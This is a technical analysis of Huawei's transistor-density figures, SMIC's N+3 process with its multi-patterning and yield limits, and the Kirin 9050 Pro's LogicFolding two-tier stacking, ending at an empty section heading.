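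The first participant answered that the trend line on the slide plots the simple formula, with a note below it about utilisation of 60–75%. He now thought Huawei was probably using the dimensions of a 7nm process, but he did not rule out a reduction in cell height. He added that the reduction in chip area would have been a better basis for measuring density.

Stacking is a much more likely explanation. A gate pitch of 50 nm would be close to the 48 nm that Ahmad and Wagner regard as the practical limit even with EUV. Even after two further generations of improvements that SMIC might make, they expected a gate pitch of 53 nm and a cell height of 170 nm. Huawei would have had to move beyond that stage within a year while describing the process as unchanged. The photographs of two stacked pieces of silicon also support the stacking explanation.

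In the July version of He's paper, the stacked chip's core area is 62.5% of its predecessor's, according to TechSoda. The same circuits in that area would be 1.6 times as dense, close to the claimed factor of 1.53. The figures are roughly consistent with a gain measured by footprint, although the area data also comes from Huawei and the two chips' circuits are not identical.

Stacking doesn't fully explain how He arrived at 238 MTr/mm². Two full tiers of N+3 logic would give 308 MTr/mm² by her formula, so she must have reduced the result by about 23% or used different assumptions for one of the tiers. The DTCO factor on the slide may contain this adjustment, but nobody outside the company can reproduce the figure without knowing the factor's value.

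### Is the formula wrong?

For planar chips, the formula, which He states openly, correctly gives the number of transistors in a row of logic without gaps, and a laboratory can check the result with only two measurements. Nenni's claim in his opening post that Huawei had started "calculating transistor density wrong" is therefore too harsh for these chips. The formula also works for comparing planar chips whose cells have similar proportions. Gate pitch and cell height both shrank by about 9.5% between SMIC's N+2 and N+3, so density rose by about 22% by either method.

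Huawei's density figures are misleading when compared with other companies' Bohr densities. N+3 has a Bohr density of 113 MTr/mm², 18% less than the roughly 138 of TSMC's 5nm process, but Huawei's figure of 155 makes it look denser. That is 36% higher than N+3's Bohr density even without stacking, so counting every tier of a stacked chip explains only part of the difference between the two measures.

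Nenni's criticism is more justified for stacked chips, because He's paper presents 238 MTr/mm² as the result of a formula that does not produce it. The projection of more than 400 MTr/mm² has the same problem, and the paper doesn't give the gate pitch, cell height or number of tiers used to calculate it.

Huawei could settle the matter by publishing the Bohr density and SRAM cell size of each tier, and the share of area lost to stacking. Firms that take chips apart could easily verify the density, as Bohr noted of his metric.

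## What SMIC's 7nm-class process can do

Huawei has sold phones with 7nm-class chips from SMIC since 2023. Two research firms have cut open the newest planar chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, so outside measurements are available for this part of Huawei's plan.

Before the export controls, Huawei had little need for SMIC's best process. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it was one of TSMC's largest customers, the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, and one of the first for 5nm. Its business with TSMC ended in late 2020. Huawei then bought Qualcomm processors for its best phones, but export controls limited it to versions without 5G.

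SMIC was shipping its first 7nm-class generation, N+1, by 2022. Huawei returned to its own phone processors in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, made on SMIC's N+2 process, and used the same process for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the chips to N+2, though they had not taken apart a Kirin 9020 themselves and relied on another analyst's photographs.

The evidence for N+3 is more direct. SMIC had published no roadmap, and observers had guessed that the Kirin 9030 used a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3 from the chip's structure and dimensions. A week later, TechInsights reported that the Kirin 9030 Pro also used N+3. The firm's *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

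The step from N+2 to N+3 let Huawei fit more on a chip of almost the same size. The Kirin 9020 and 9030 are both about 140 mm², but the 9030 has four mid-sized processor cores instead of three, six graphics units instead of four, and larger caches. Each mid-sized core shrank by about 22% with almost no change in its architecture. Smaller standard cells explain about 18 percentage points of that, and a tighter layout probably explains the rest.

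### Printing fine lines without EUV

The closest spacing that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light (λ) and on its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects:

Smallest pitch = 0.5 × λ ÷ NA

Advanced DUV machines have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. With 193 nm light, their theoretical limit is about 71 nm, and factories usually stay closer to 80 nm. N+3's finest wires, at 32.5 nm, are far below either figure. An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 has a theoretical limit of about 20 nm, so it could print such wires in one exposure.

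SMIC gets below the DUV limit with a form of multi-patterning that uses the sides of a printed line as a template:

1. The machine prints lines 128 nm apart, and the factory etches them into a temporary layer.
2. The factory coats the wafer with a thin, even film, which covers the tops and sides of the lines and the floor between them.
3. An etch that works straight down removes the film from the tops and the floor. A thin wall, called a spacer, remains on each side of every line.
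4. Another etch removes the original lines and leaves the spacers. There are now two spacers for every printed line, 64 nm apart.
5. The factory etches this pattern into another temporary layer and repeats steps 2 to 4, with the new lines as the template. The spacing falls to 32 nm.

The process is self-aligned double patterning if it stops after step 4 and self-aligned quadruple patterning if it includes step 5. The numbers in this example are the ones Ahmad and Wagner inferred for N+3's transistor fins. The spacing in the processor cores had more than one possible explanation, so they also used the spacing in a memory block to work out the pattern.

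They also think SMIC used quadruple patterning for the finest wires and double patterning for the next two layers. TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning for its closest wires, which are about 40 nm apart.

### What the extra steps cost

Every exposure needs a mask, the plate that carries the pattern. Spacers form long parallel lines joined at the ends, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. At a pitch of 32.5 nm, many cuts are too close together for a single DUV exposure, so the factory must divide them among several masks.

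The additional masks also bring alignment errors. Spacers form directly against the printed line, so the doubling itself does not require the machine to align a second exposure with the first, but cutting the wires does. Neighbouring wires in N+3's finest layer are only about 10 nm apart, so a cut that lands roughly 5 nm off target can miss part of its own wire or damage the next one.

Small errors in the film's thickness or the printed line's width also carry through to the finished wires. In N+3's finest layer, Ahmad and Wagner measured widths that alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, which they attribute to quadruple patterning. The trenches that hold these wires narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above. Some narrowing is intentional because it helps copper fill the trench, but the tight spacing increases it.

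Each additional step can also ruin chips. If 40 extra steps each spoiled 0.5% of the chips, together they would spoil about 18%. Real losses vary widely from step to step, but they compound in the same way. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 matches N6 in density but not in maturity or cost.

### Why the finest wires don't decide the comparison

Chips have many layers of wiring, numbered upwards from M0, which is just above the transistors. The table shows dimensions for the lowest layers, based on Ahmad and Wagner's data. Most of the N+2 values are calculated from their reported percentage changes.

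| Dimension in nm | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |

M2 is the first layer to carry signals across several cells, whereas M0 wires stay inside a cell. Ahmad and Wagner consider M2 the most important layer because it limits the wiring of whole circuit blocks. From N+2 to N+3, SMIC reduced the M0 pitch by 19% but the M2 pitch by only 5%. At 40 nm, the M2 pitch is already at the limit of double patterning.

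N+3 has three M1 wires for every two gates, while N6 has one for each gate. The extra wires give designers more freedom in connecting a cell but complicate the layout and patterning. SMIC accepted the added complexity to gain density without EUV.

This is why N+3 isn't a better process than Intel's 18A, even though N+3's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are 36 nm apart. 18A supports an M0 pitch of 32 nm, slightly finer than SMIC's, but Panther Lake uses looser wiring because it relies heavily on larger, faster cells. Intel also supplies power through the back of the chip, which leaves the front for signal wires, so they don't need to be packed as tightly. N+3 has to fit power wires 55 nm wide along the top and bottom of every cell. The Tom's Hardware article *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* makes the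 comparison in its headline but rejects the idea that N+3 is as competitive as 18A.

### Layout savings

SMIC also saved space within the cells. N+3 uses two fins per transistor, while the earliest FinFET processes used three or four. Fewer fins make a cell shorter but carry less current, so the transistor switches more slowly. SMIC partly makes up for this with proportionally taller fins, about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. This shape gives the current more room and the gate better control over it. Ahmad and Wagner took these measurements from a handful of cuts and treat the figures as approximate.

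The second saving comes from moving the contact that connects each gate to the wiring. Manufacturers traditionally put it to one side, over the insulation between transistors, where it cannot touch other contacts. N+3, unlike N6, puts it directly above the working part of the transistor, which shortens the cell but leaves less room for alignment errors. The two processes have the same gate pitch, so N+3's 5% density advantage comes entirely from its shorter cells.

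The narrow gap between neighbouring cells, called a single break, also saves space. But it changes how nearby transistors behave electrically, and the design software has to model that change accurately.

TSMC also offers N6 customers a larger, faster three-fin cell for the circuits that limit a chip's speed. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030. They suggest this is because SMIC has fewer customers to justify a second set of cells and China's design software is more limited.

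### How the Kirin 9030 Pro performs

The Kirin 9030 Pro is about as fast as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its largest core draws 4.5 W. According to Ahmad and Wagner's compilation of test results, an Apple efficiency core, the small type that handles lighter tasks, draws 1 W and is 20% faster at whole-number calculations. It therefore does about 5.4 times as much of this work per watt.

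This comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the manufacturing processes, because cores become less efficient as they approach their top speed. Apple's large M1 core from 2020 is a fairer comparison. It draws 4.5 W, about as much as Huawei's core, and is 57% faster.

A core's speed is the work it does per clock cycle multiplied by its clock speed, the number of cycles per second. The M1 core does 35% more work per cycle, so its clock is about 16% faster (1.57 ÷ 1.35). Work per cycle depends mostly on the core's design, while the clock speed a chip can sustain at a given power depends heavily on the process. By this rough division, design accounts for about two thirds of Huawei's gap with the M1 and the process for a third.

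The process probably matters more than that, because it also affects the design. A denser process gives designers more transistors for wider cores and larger caches, which increase the work a core does per cycle. Ahmad and Wagner rate Huawei's large core as roughly equal per cycle to Arm's Cortex-X2 from 2021, and they consider matching older high-end cores a real design achievement. But they think Huawei cannot match Apple and Qualcomm in the number of transistors available or in clock speed at low voltage.

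Huawei's smaller cores show how much design affects efficiency on the same process. Compared with their predecessors on N+2, the smallest cores became 45% more efficient at integer work, while the mid-sized cores became 7% less efficient because their power use rose faster than their speed. Neither type could hold its rated top speed in tests, which suggests that heat, power or stability limited them. Fully separating the effects of process and design would require testing the same core made by both SMIC and TSMC.

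Graphics improved more. The Kirin 9030 Pro is 70–79% faster than the Kirin 9020 in two standard tests, but the leading Android chips are still about 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the 9030 Pro. Those chips use much newer TSMC processes than N6, so matching N6 was not enough to make Huawei's phones competitive in speed.

### Yield

The number of working chips a factory can make depends on how many wafers it processes and on its yield, the share of chips that work, neither of which density measures. In 2025 SemiAnalysis described yields on SMIC's 7nm-class processes as poor. It blamed immaturity, export controls and the difficulty of making large chips such as Huawei's Ascend AI processors. SMIC gave Ascend a relatively small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense.

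Large chips suffer more because each one is likelier to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area:

Yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × chip area)

The research group Epoch AI calculated that if 70% of 137 mm² Kirin 9020 chips worked, only 12% of 800 mm² chips would work at the same defect density. The 70% is Epoch AI's assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's yield.

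Huawei appears to have designed its AI chips around this problem. The 2025 Ascend 910C has two pieces of logic silicon of about 665 mm² each, while the 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%.

Analysts disagree on whether N+3 is good enough for AI chips. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expected low yields on large chips and did not consider the process viable for them. Epoch AI, however, writes that SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3 and that one version was in mass production in early 2026. TechInsights could still be right about the yields. Chinese customers cannot freely buy the best foreign chips, so SMIC can find buyers at costs that would be uncompetitive elsewhere.

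### Output

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is well above Huawei's earlier plan. Each chip has two dies, or pieces of logic silicon, so the estimate amounts to about 3 million dies. Huawei was aiming for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025).

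Ascend sales overstate what SMIC has achieved. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips by the end of March 2026. But many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch AI writes that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, despite export controls.

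Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, a tighter limit for 2026 than SMIC's logic. About 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory instead, and another 430,000 rely on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025. China's own high-bandwidth memory would be enough for only about 240,000 chips.

A rough calculation supports this view, but the result depends heavily on yield. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 143 dies of 400 mm². If SMIC's yield on phone chips is 70%, its yield on these larger dies would be 35%, and it would need about 3,600 wafers a month. If the phone-chip yield were 50%, the yield on the larger dies would fall to 13%, and the same output would take about 9,400 wafers a month.

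Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC aims to increase its 7nm and 5nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. The Ascend 950 would take between a fifth and half of that starting capacity in these two cases. Ten million phone chips the size of the Kirin 9030 Pro would also take about 32,000 wafers at a yield of 70%.

Other companies want the same capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called this capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. This does not contradict Epoch AI, which looked at Huawei alone. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity overall in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company told customers to expect "fairer pricing". The 93.7%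 figure includes SMIC's older processes, so the 7nm-class lines could be busier or less busy.

More capacity may come from outside SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to its competitor Hua Hong. But a licence does not guarantee a good yield, and Hua Hong would need to master the same multi-patterning steps.

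## How stacking circuits raises the density figure

SMIC can fit only so many transistors into one layer without EUV, so Huawei uses LogicFolding to put another layer over the same area.

### How Huawei folds a circuit

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. In each step, signals leave one group of flip-flops, pass through a chain of logic gates and must reach the next group before the clock ticks again. The slowest chain, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. On a planar chip, the gates in this chain can lie far apart, and the wires between them cause much of the delay. LogicFolding moves some of these gates to another tier, directly above or below the rest.

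Making a two-tier chip involves five main steps:

1. Engineers split a circuit block into two parts and decide where wires will cross between them.
2. The factory makes each part on its own wafer, with its own transistors and wiring. The wiring ends in a flat insulating surface dotted with copper pads.
3. A machine turns one wafer face down and presses it onto the other so that the pads meet. The insulating surfaces stick together, and heat joins the copper. This is hybrid bonding, which needs no solder.
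4. The factory grinds down the back of one wafer. A new wafer is about three quarters of a millimetre thick, far too thick for narrow conductors to pass through.
5. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical conductors through the thinned silicon, connect the stack to the package below and bring in power.

The copper pads carry signals between the tiers, while the TSVs carry power and the signals that enter or leave the chip. Jason (2026), in *"Folding" the Wafer*, points out that some early Chinese commentary confused the two. There are also far more pads than TSVs. The video channel Geekerwan, which had a laboratory slice open a Kirin 9050 Pro, counted about 80,000 TSVs, according to Bùi. Huawei puts the number of vertical connections between the tiers at around 50 million, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026).

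Huawei bonds whole wafers, then cuts them into chips. The alternative is to cut one wafer first and place its chips individually on the other. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan told TechSoda that export controls on equipment for placing individual chips are strict, while wafer bonding machines, a speciality of the Austrian company EVG, are easier to get. He said the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech can supply machines for the pitch Huawei needs.

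Bonding whole wafers has drawbacks. Chips on both wafers must be the same size, and the factory cannot discard faulty ones before joining the wafers. The two halves of a circuit also come from different wafers, so their transistors may switch at slightly different speeds. He writes that this variation is much greater than the variation within one wafer and mainly affects the timing of the clock signal.

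### Folding a block and stacking a memory chip

AMD has sold stacked processors for years. Its 3D V-Cache places a separate memory chip above or below a processor, so the split is between two units that already communicate through a limited set of wires. The processor's own logic stays in one tier. LogicFolding can split a single logic block across tiers. Ahmad and Wagner consider this a more aggressive form of stacking because it shortens paths within the logic itself.

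The chip that Huawei sells is closer to V-Cache than this description suggests. According to Bùi, most of the calculation units in the chip's largest processor core are on the upper tier, directly above the core's caches. Each major block spans both tiers, and the joints are much denser than AMD's. But the division within that core is largely between logic and memory, and Downing questioned how much logic the chip stacks.

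Huawei has kept to its own definition, because He wrote in May that LogicFolding divides "digital, analog, and memory circuits" across tiers. She also called the first version "deliberately conservative" and said Huawei had folded only selected critical paths.

### Why bond pitch decides what engineers can split

Every signal that crosses between tiers needs its own joint. With a bond pitch of 1.5 µm, a square grid has about 444,000 joints per square millimetre. At 9 µm, the pitch Jason gives for V-Cache, it has about 12,300, or 36 times fewer. Huawei's total of 50 million joints is about what a 1.5 µm grid would hold if it covered a whole 121 mm² tier of the Kirin 9050 Pro.

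According to TrendForce, only 10–15% of these joints carry signals, which works out to 5 to 7.5 million. The others presumably deliver power, serve as spares or hold the wafers together.

He judges the joints by what she calls the gear ratio:

Gear ratio = bond pitch ÷ pitch of the top metal wires

The wafers meet at the top of their wiring, so the spacing of the top wires matters. Huawei's top wires repeat about every 720 nm and the joints every 1,500 nm, a ratio of about 2.1. She recommends keeping the ratio below roughly 3 and aiming for 1. At a ratio of 2, there is one joint for every two parallel wires, so some wires have to bend sideways to reach a joint and then bend back on the other tier. He calls this "bird-cage routing" and writes that the overhead practically disappears at a ratio of 1.

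With coarser joints, at a pitch of 9 µm, the ratio would be 12.5, and only one wire in 12 or 13 would have a joint nearby. The other wires would have to take detours, which could use up the distance that folding was supposed to save. The designer would therefore have to divide the chip where few wires cross, usually between a complete logic block and a complete memory block, as in V-Cache. When the two pitches match, engineers can divide a circuit cell by cell, according to TechSoda's account of the July version of He's paper. TrendForce reports that Huawei plans to reach a 720 nm bond pitch within three years and that its test chips for 2027 are already at 1 µm.

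The number of joints per square millimetre is a more reliable guide to what engineers can split than the gear ratio, because a company could also lower the ratio by making the top wires coarser, without adding any joints. In the planar Kirin 9030 Pro, Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm in the two top layers and 148 nm in the layer below. None of these is 720 nm, so Huawei seems to have changed the upper wiring for the stacked chip.

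By that measure, engineers are still far from placing each cell on whichever tier they like. N+3 logic has about 77 million transistors per square millimetre at Huawei's utilisation, equal to 19 million simple gates of four transistors. That leaves one joint for every 43 gates, or one for every 290 to 430 gates if only signal joints count. Most connections must still stay within one tier, although he writes that to a designer the tiers "behave as a single continuous fabric". At a pitch of 720 nm there would be one joint for every 10 gates.

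### Why shorter wires save time and energy

To send a signal, a gate has to charge or discharge the wire connected to it. A wire twice as long has twice the resistance, which slows the current, and twice the capacitance, so it needs twice the charge. The delay of a plain wire therefore grows with the square of its length:

Delay ≈ ½ × resistance × capacitance

Suppose each micrometre of a fine copper wire has a resistance of 10 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads (fF). These are plausible round numbers, not Huawei's data. A 200 µm wire then has 2,000 ohms, 40 fF and a delay of 40 picoseconds (ps). A 100 µm wire has 1,000 ohms, 20 fF and a delay of 10 ps. Halving the length therefore cuts the delay by 30 ps, about 9% of a clock cycle at 3.1 gigahertz.

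Real savings are usually smaller, because designers add buffers to long wires. These small circuits refresh the signal, so the delay grows only roughly in proportion to the wire's length. Buffers also take up space and power, so needing fewer of them is another benefit of shorter wires. In a representative core, He reports over 50% fewer buffers in the clock network and about 30% less wire. She also reports a 25% reduction in clock skew, the difference in the clock signal's arrival time at different parts of the circuit.

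Simple geometry supports the wire figure. If engineers fold a square block into two equal halves, each side shrinks to 71% of its former length (1 ÷ √2), and wires that shrink in proportion become 29% shorter. TrendForce, citing Huawei's September paper, gives a reduction of 20% for typical wiring in a core and up to 70% for some critical paths. The 20% figure fits the July paper, in which the folded core's area is 62.5% of its predecessor's, because shrinking in proportion to that area would make wires about 21% shorter (√0.625 ≈ 0.79). The reported numbers all come from Huawei, but they are consistent with each other.

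Shorter wires also save energy because they have less capacitance. The energy needed to switch a wire is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage, so a wire 20% shorter uses 20% less energy at the same voltage. Designers can save more by giving up some of the speed they gained, because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. In Huawei's July data, the new core needed 0.9 V instead of 1.1 V for the same performance, according to TechSoda. The lower voltage alone would cut switching energy by a third.

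The total energy saving depends on the share of the chip's energy that goes into moving data. TrendForce reports that Huawei puts this share at more than 80% for a phone chip module. In May, He gave the same percentage for a large AI cluster, where data travels between machines, so it is doubtful whether the figure was measured on phone chips.

The vertical connection has resistance and capacitance too. A signal has to climb through the wiring of one tier, cross the joint and descend through the wiring of the other. He therefore sets a condition for folding:

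Time saved by shorter wires > time added by the vertical connection

In the example above, suppose the vertical connection adds 5 ps. Shortening a wire from 200 to 100 µm saves 30 ps, so folding is worthwhile. Shortening one from 40 to 20 µm saves only 1.2 ps, so folding makes the circuit slower. Folding breaks even at a wire length of about 82 µm, assuming that it halves the length. This is why folding suits long wires and why Huawei began with selected paths.

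He writes that critical paths in phone chips and memory already meet the condition, and that more circuits will do so as the bond pitch shrinks. Memory benefits because long wires run across each block to select and read its cells. She reports that folding raised the operating frequency of SRAM by more than 40%. Jason estimates that a bond pad has as much capacitance as 2.5 µm of ordinary wire, far less than the roughly 100 µm of wire it replaces. His estimate leaves out the vertical connection through the wiring layers.

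### From 155 to 238

If Huawei stacked two equal tiers and lost no space, the density would double from 155 to 310 MTr/mm² of footprint. Huawei reports 238, so the second tier adds 83 MTr/mm² instead of 155.

TSVs account for part of the shortfall. Each one needs a keep-out zone, an area around it without transistors, and He acknowledges that these zones displace standard cells. According to Bùi, Geekerwan's teardown put the loss at about 8% of the lower tier's usable area. With two equal tiers, that would lower the density by only 12 MTr/mm².

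The 8% is hard to reconcile with Huawei's dimensions. Divided among 80,000 TSVs, it comes to about 120 µm² each. The TSV pitch in He's paper is less than 6 µm, which would allow each one less than 36 µm². Either the TSVs in the finished chip are more widely spaced than the paper suggests, or the 8% includes other losses.

The TSVs also block other wires, because they pass through nearly all the wiring layers and end one layer below the top. Huawei plans to end them at the sixth layer in later chips, which He says would free more than 30% of the upper wiring.

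Unequal tiers probably account for more of the gap. Bùi reports that the upper tier is made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one on the older N+2, as does an analyst cited by IT之家, though this remains unconfirmed. By Huawei's formula, N+2 has a density of 126 MTr/mm². The sum then looks like this:

| Assumption | MTr/mm² of footprint |
|---|---|
| Two full N+3 tiers | 310 |
| N+3 above, N+2 below | 281 |
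| The same, with 8% of the lower tier lost to TSVs | 271 |
| Huawei's figure | 238 |

The remaining 33 MTr/mm² could come from selective folding. He's paper confirms that Huawei folded only some paths but does not give their share of the chip. Jason estimated in May that Huawei had folded about 70% of the area. Jason assumed that keep-out zones and bonding would reduce the maximum gain from 100% to 80%, and divided Huawei's rounded gain of 55% by 80%. If the only overhead were the 8% loss from the teardown, the maximum gain would be 92% and the folded share 58%.

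Both results are based on the assumptions that the two tiers are equal and that the chip has only one layer of circuits wherever Huawei did not fold the logic. The lower tier actually extends under the whole chip. The arithmetic shows that 238 is a plausible figure for a two-tier chip, but it does not show how Huawei calculated that figure.

### Footprint and silicon area

A factory has to process two square millimetres of silicon for each square millimetre of a two-tier chip's footprint. Huawei's 238 MTr/mm² therefore comes to 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, 23% lower than the planar chip's 155 million.

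For a circuit of 10 billion transistors, Huawei's figures give:

| | Planar, 155 MTr/mm² | Two tiers, 238 MTr/mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | 64.5 mm² | 42.0 mm² |
| Silicon processed | 64.5 mm² | 84.0 mm² |

Folding makes the circuit's footprint 35% smaller but uses 30% more silicon.

Footprint, the area seen from above, is the right measure for wire length because signals travel across it and the vertical distance is tiny. It also matters in a phone, where space is scarce. TechSoda suggests that the smaller core could make room for a larger battery. That may be optimistic, because Ahmad and Wagner found that the memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro sits on top of the processor. If Huawei keeps this arrangement, a smaller processor won't save space on the circuit board unless the memory package can shrink too. Huawei can also use the saved area for more cores or cache, which benefits the buyer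 without making the chip smaller.

Silicon area is the better measure of manufacturing cost. Both wafers go through every patterning step, and the factory must then bond them, thin one and add the TSVs. The additional silicon also brings more defects. Because the factory cannot sort out bad chips before bonding, a faulty tier spoils the working tier it is bonded to. If defects are spread evenly and 70% of planar chips work, 30% more silicon would lower the yield to about 63%, before any losses from bonding.

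Huawei says those losses are negligible. He Tingbo gives a yield of about 100% "with smart redundancy", meaning that spare connections take over from failed ones. The spares are essential because even the TSV failure rate she gives, below 100 per million, allows up to eight failures among the 80,000 in each chip.

The cost does not have to rise in proportion to the silicon area. A lower tier made on N+2 would not need the quadruple patterning that N+3 uses for its finest wires, so its wafer should be cheaper, though neither company has published a price.

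Silicon area also determines how much of SMIC's limited capacity each phone uses. The Kirin 9050 Pro's two tiers use about 241 mm² of silicon, 72% more than the roughly 140 mm² in the planar Kirin 9030 Pro, although the two chips don't contain the same circuits.

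## What the first stacked chip shows

Huawei published test data on the Kirin 9050 Pro in May, July and September 2026. The first phone with the chip went on sale on 12 September, and within about three weeks outsiders had tested the chip's speed and power use, photographed its silicon and cut one open. Their results broadly support Huawei's figures for processor power, but nobody outside the company has checked the density figure.

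### Huawei's own tests

Huawei compares the chip with the Kirin 9030 Pro, its planar phone chip from 2025. In the May paper, He reported that the performance core, the fastest type of processor core on the chip, was 41% more power-efficient and ran at an almost 13% higher clock frequency. She did not give the voltage, temperature or workload. She also wrote that a method of adjusting the clock signal on finished chips had by itself added more than 5% to performance. Engineers could presumably use that method on a planar chip, so stacking may not account for all the improvement.

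In July, He Tingbo corrected the 41% figure from a gain in efficiency to a cut in power at equal performance, which is a much stronger claim. *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (ZeR0, 2026) lists the changes between the two versions of her paper. A chip that is 41% more efficient uses 29% less power for the same work (1 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 0.71), while one that uses 41% less power is 69% more efficient (1 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.69). She also changed the basis for her yearly improvement factor α from production experience to what Huawei expects over the next decade.

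The July version also gave test conditions, as reported in 羊城晚报's *华为“韬定律”V2版正式发布，在AI算力领域将“大展拳脚”* (2026). Huawei tested both chips at 25°C and lowered the stacked chip's voltage until its core ran at the same speed as the old one. The voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 V, and power fell to 59% of the earlier level. When Huawei kept the voltage at 1.1 V, the core's clock frequency rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz. The July version gave power as a ratio, not in watts, and these tests covered only the performance core.

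The September paper was a reply to critics who expected stacked chips to overheat. It added results for three other parts of the chip. The GPU handles graphics, the NPU runs AI models, and the DSP processes signals such as sound. The table combines the July data for the processor core with the September results, as 李 describes them in *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文*. TOPS stands for trillion operations per second.

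| Part of the chip | Work held equal | Clock | Voltage | Power | Power per area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance core | Same speed | −9% | 1.1 to 0.9 V | −41% | −5.6% |
| GPU | 61 frames per second | – | About 0.2 V lower | −58% | – |
| NPU | 29 TOPS | −63% | 0.85 to 0.55 V | −66% | −73% |
| DSP | Same task | – | – | −25% | +24% |

### Where the savings came from

Huawei attributes the savings to architecture and says it used no new lithography. But architecture includes more than stacking, and much of the NPU's saving came from making it larger.

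The new NPU does the same work as the old one at a 63% lower clock frequency, so it must do about 2.7 times as much per clock cycle (1 ÷ 0.37). Its power fell by 66% and its power per area by 73%, so its footprint grew by about 26% (0.34 ÷ 0.27). If it fills both tiers, it uses about 2.5 times as much silicon as the old one. A large circuit running slowly can work at a lower voltage, and the drop from 0.85 to 0.55 V would by itself cut switching energy by 58%.

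Engineers could do the same on a planar chip if they had the space. Stacking gave Huawei that space without a larger footprint, which is an advantage in a phone. Shorter wires may therefore not account for the whole 66% power saving. The same caution applies to the GPU, because Huawei doubled the GPU's computing units and cache, according to IT之家.

The processor core is a better test of folding, since many programs run one step after another and cannot use extra units. The lower voltage explains a saving of about 33%. To reach 41%, the core must also use about 12% less energy for the same work at the same voltage (0.59 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.88). Shorter wires could account for that, but so could changes to the core's design. The new core matches the old one's performance at a 9% lower clock speed, so it does about 10% more work per cycle. Faster cache access might explain this, and folding could have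 contributed to it.

Tian Feng, the head of a Chinese research institute, thought the results were more significant. Foundries' new processes routinely improve both density and power, and TSMC promises both for A14, but Tian said in 财联社's *韬定律，细节再公开* (2026) that conventional shrinking could not improve both in one generation. He was more convincing when he pointed out that Huawei had tested a mass-produced chip part by part rather than relying on simulations.

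### Power at full speed

Huawei's comparisons at equal performance show the stacked chip at its coolest. At its top clock frequency, the chip may draw more power than its predecessor.

He's figures allow a rough estimate of the new performance core's power per area. The core matches the old one when running at about 2.5 gigahertz, so at 3.1 gigahertz it should be about 24% faster. At 1.1 V it uses 88% as much energy for the same work, so its power at full speed would be about 9% higher than the old core's (0.88 × 1.24 ≈ 1.09). If it takes up 62.5% of the old core's area, as the July data suggest, its power per area would be about 75% higher. This estimate assumes that nearly all power goes into switching, which is reasonable because the September paper puts that share at about 90% in typical phone use.

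The 5.6% reduction in power per area applies when the phone limits the core's speed. At full speed, the core produces much more heat per square millimetre, which a phone can tolerate in short bursts but less easily during a long game or video export.

Huawei also avoided some of the most difficult cases by not folding power-hungry circuits and by keeping hot parts apart, as described in 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026). It placed the hottest parts where heat could escape most easily. Without such precautions, folding can concentrate heat, as it did in the DSP. The DSP's total power fell by a quarter, but its area fell by 40%, so each square millimetre ran hotter. Huawei says it has fixed this in the next chip.

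In November the company again made its own figures unclear. According to 凤凰网科技, it advertised efficiency gains of 41% for the large core and 66% for the NPU, the same percentages that He had given as reductions in power. For the GPU it advertised a 45% gain, although a 58% cut in power at equal performance would be a 138% gain in efficiency. The 45% may come from a test at higher speed, but nobody can reconcile the two numbers without knowing the test conditions.

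### The two dies

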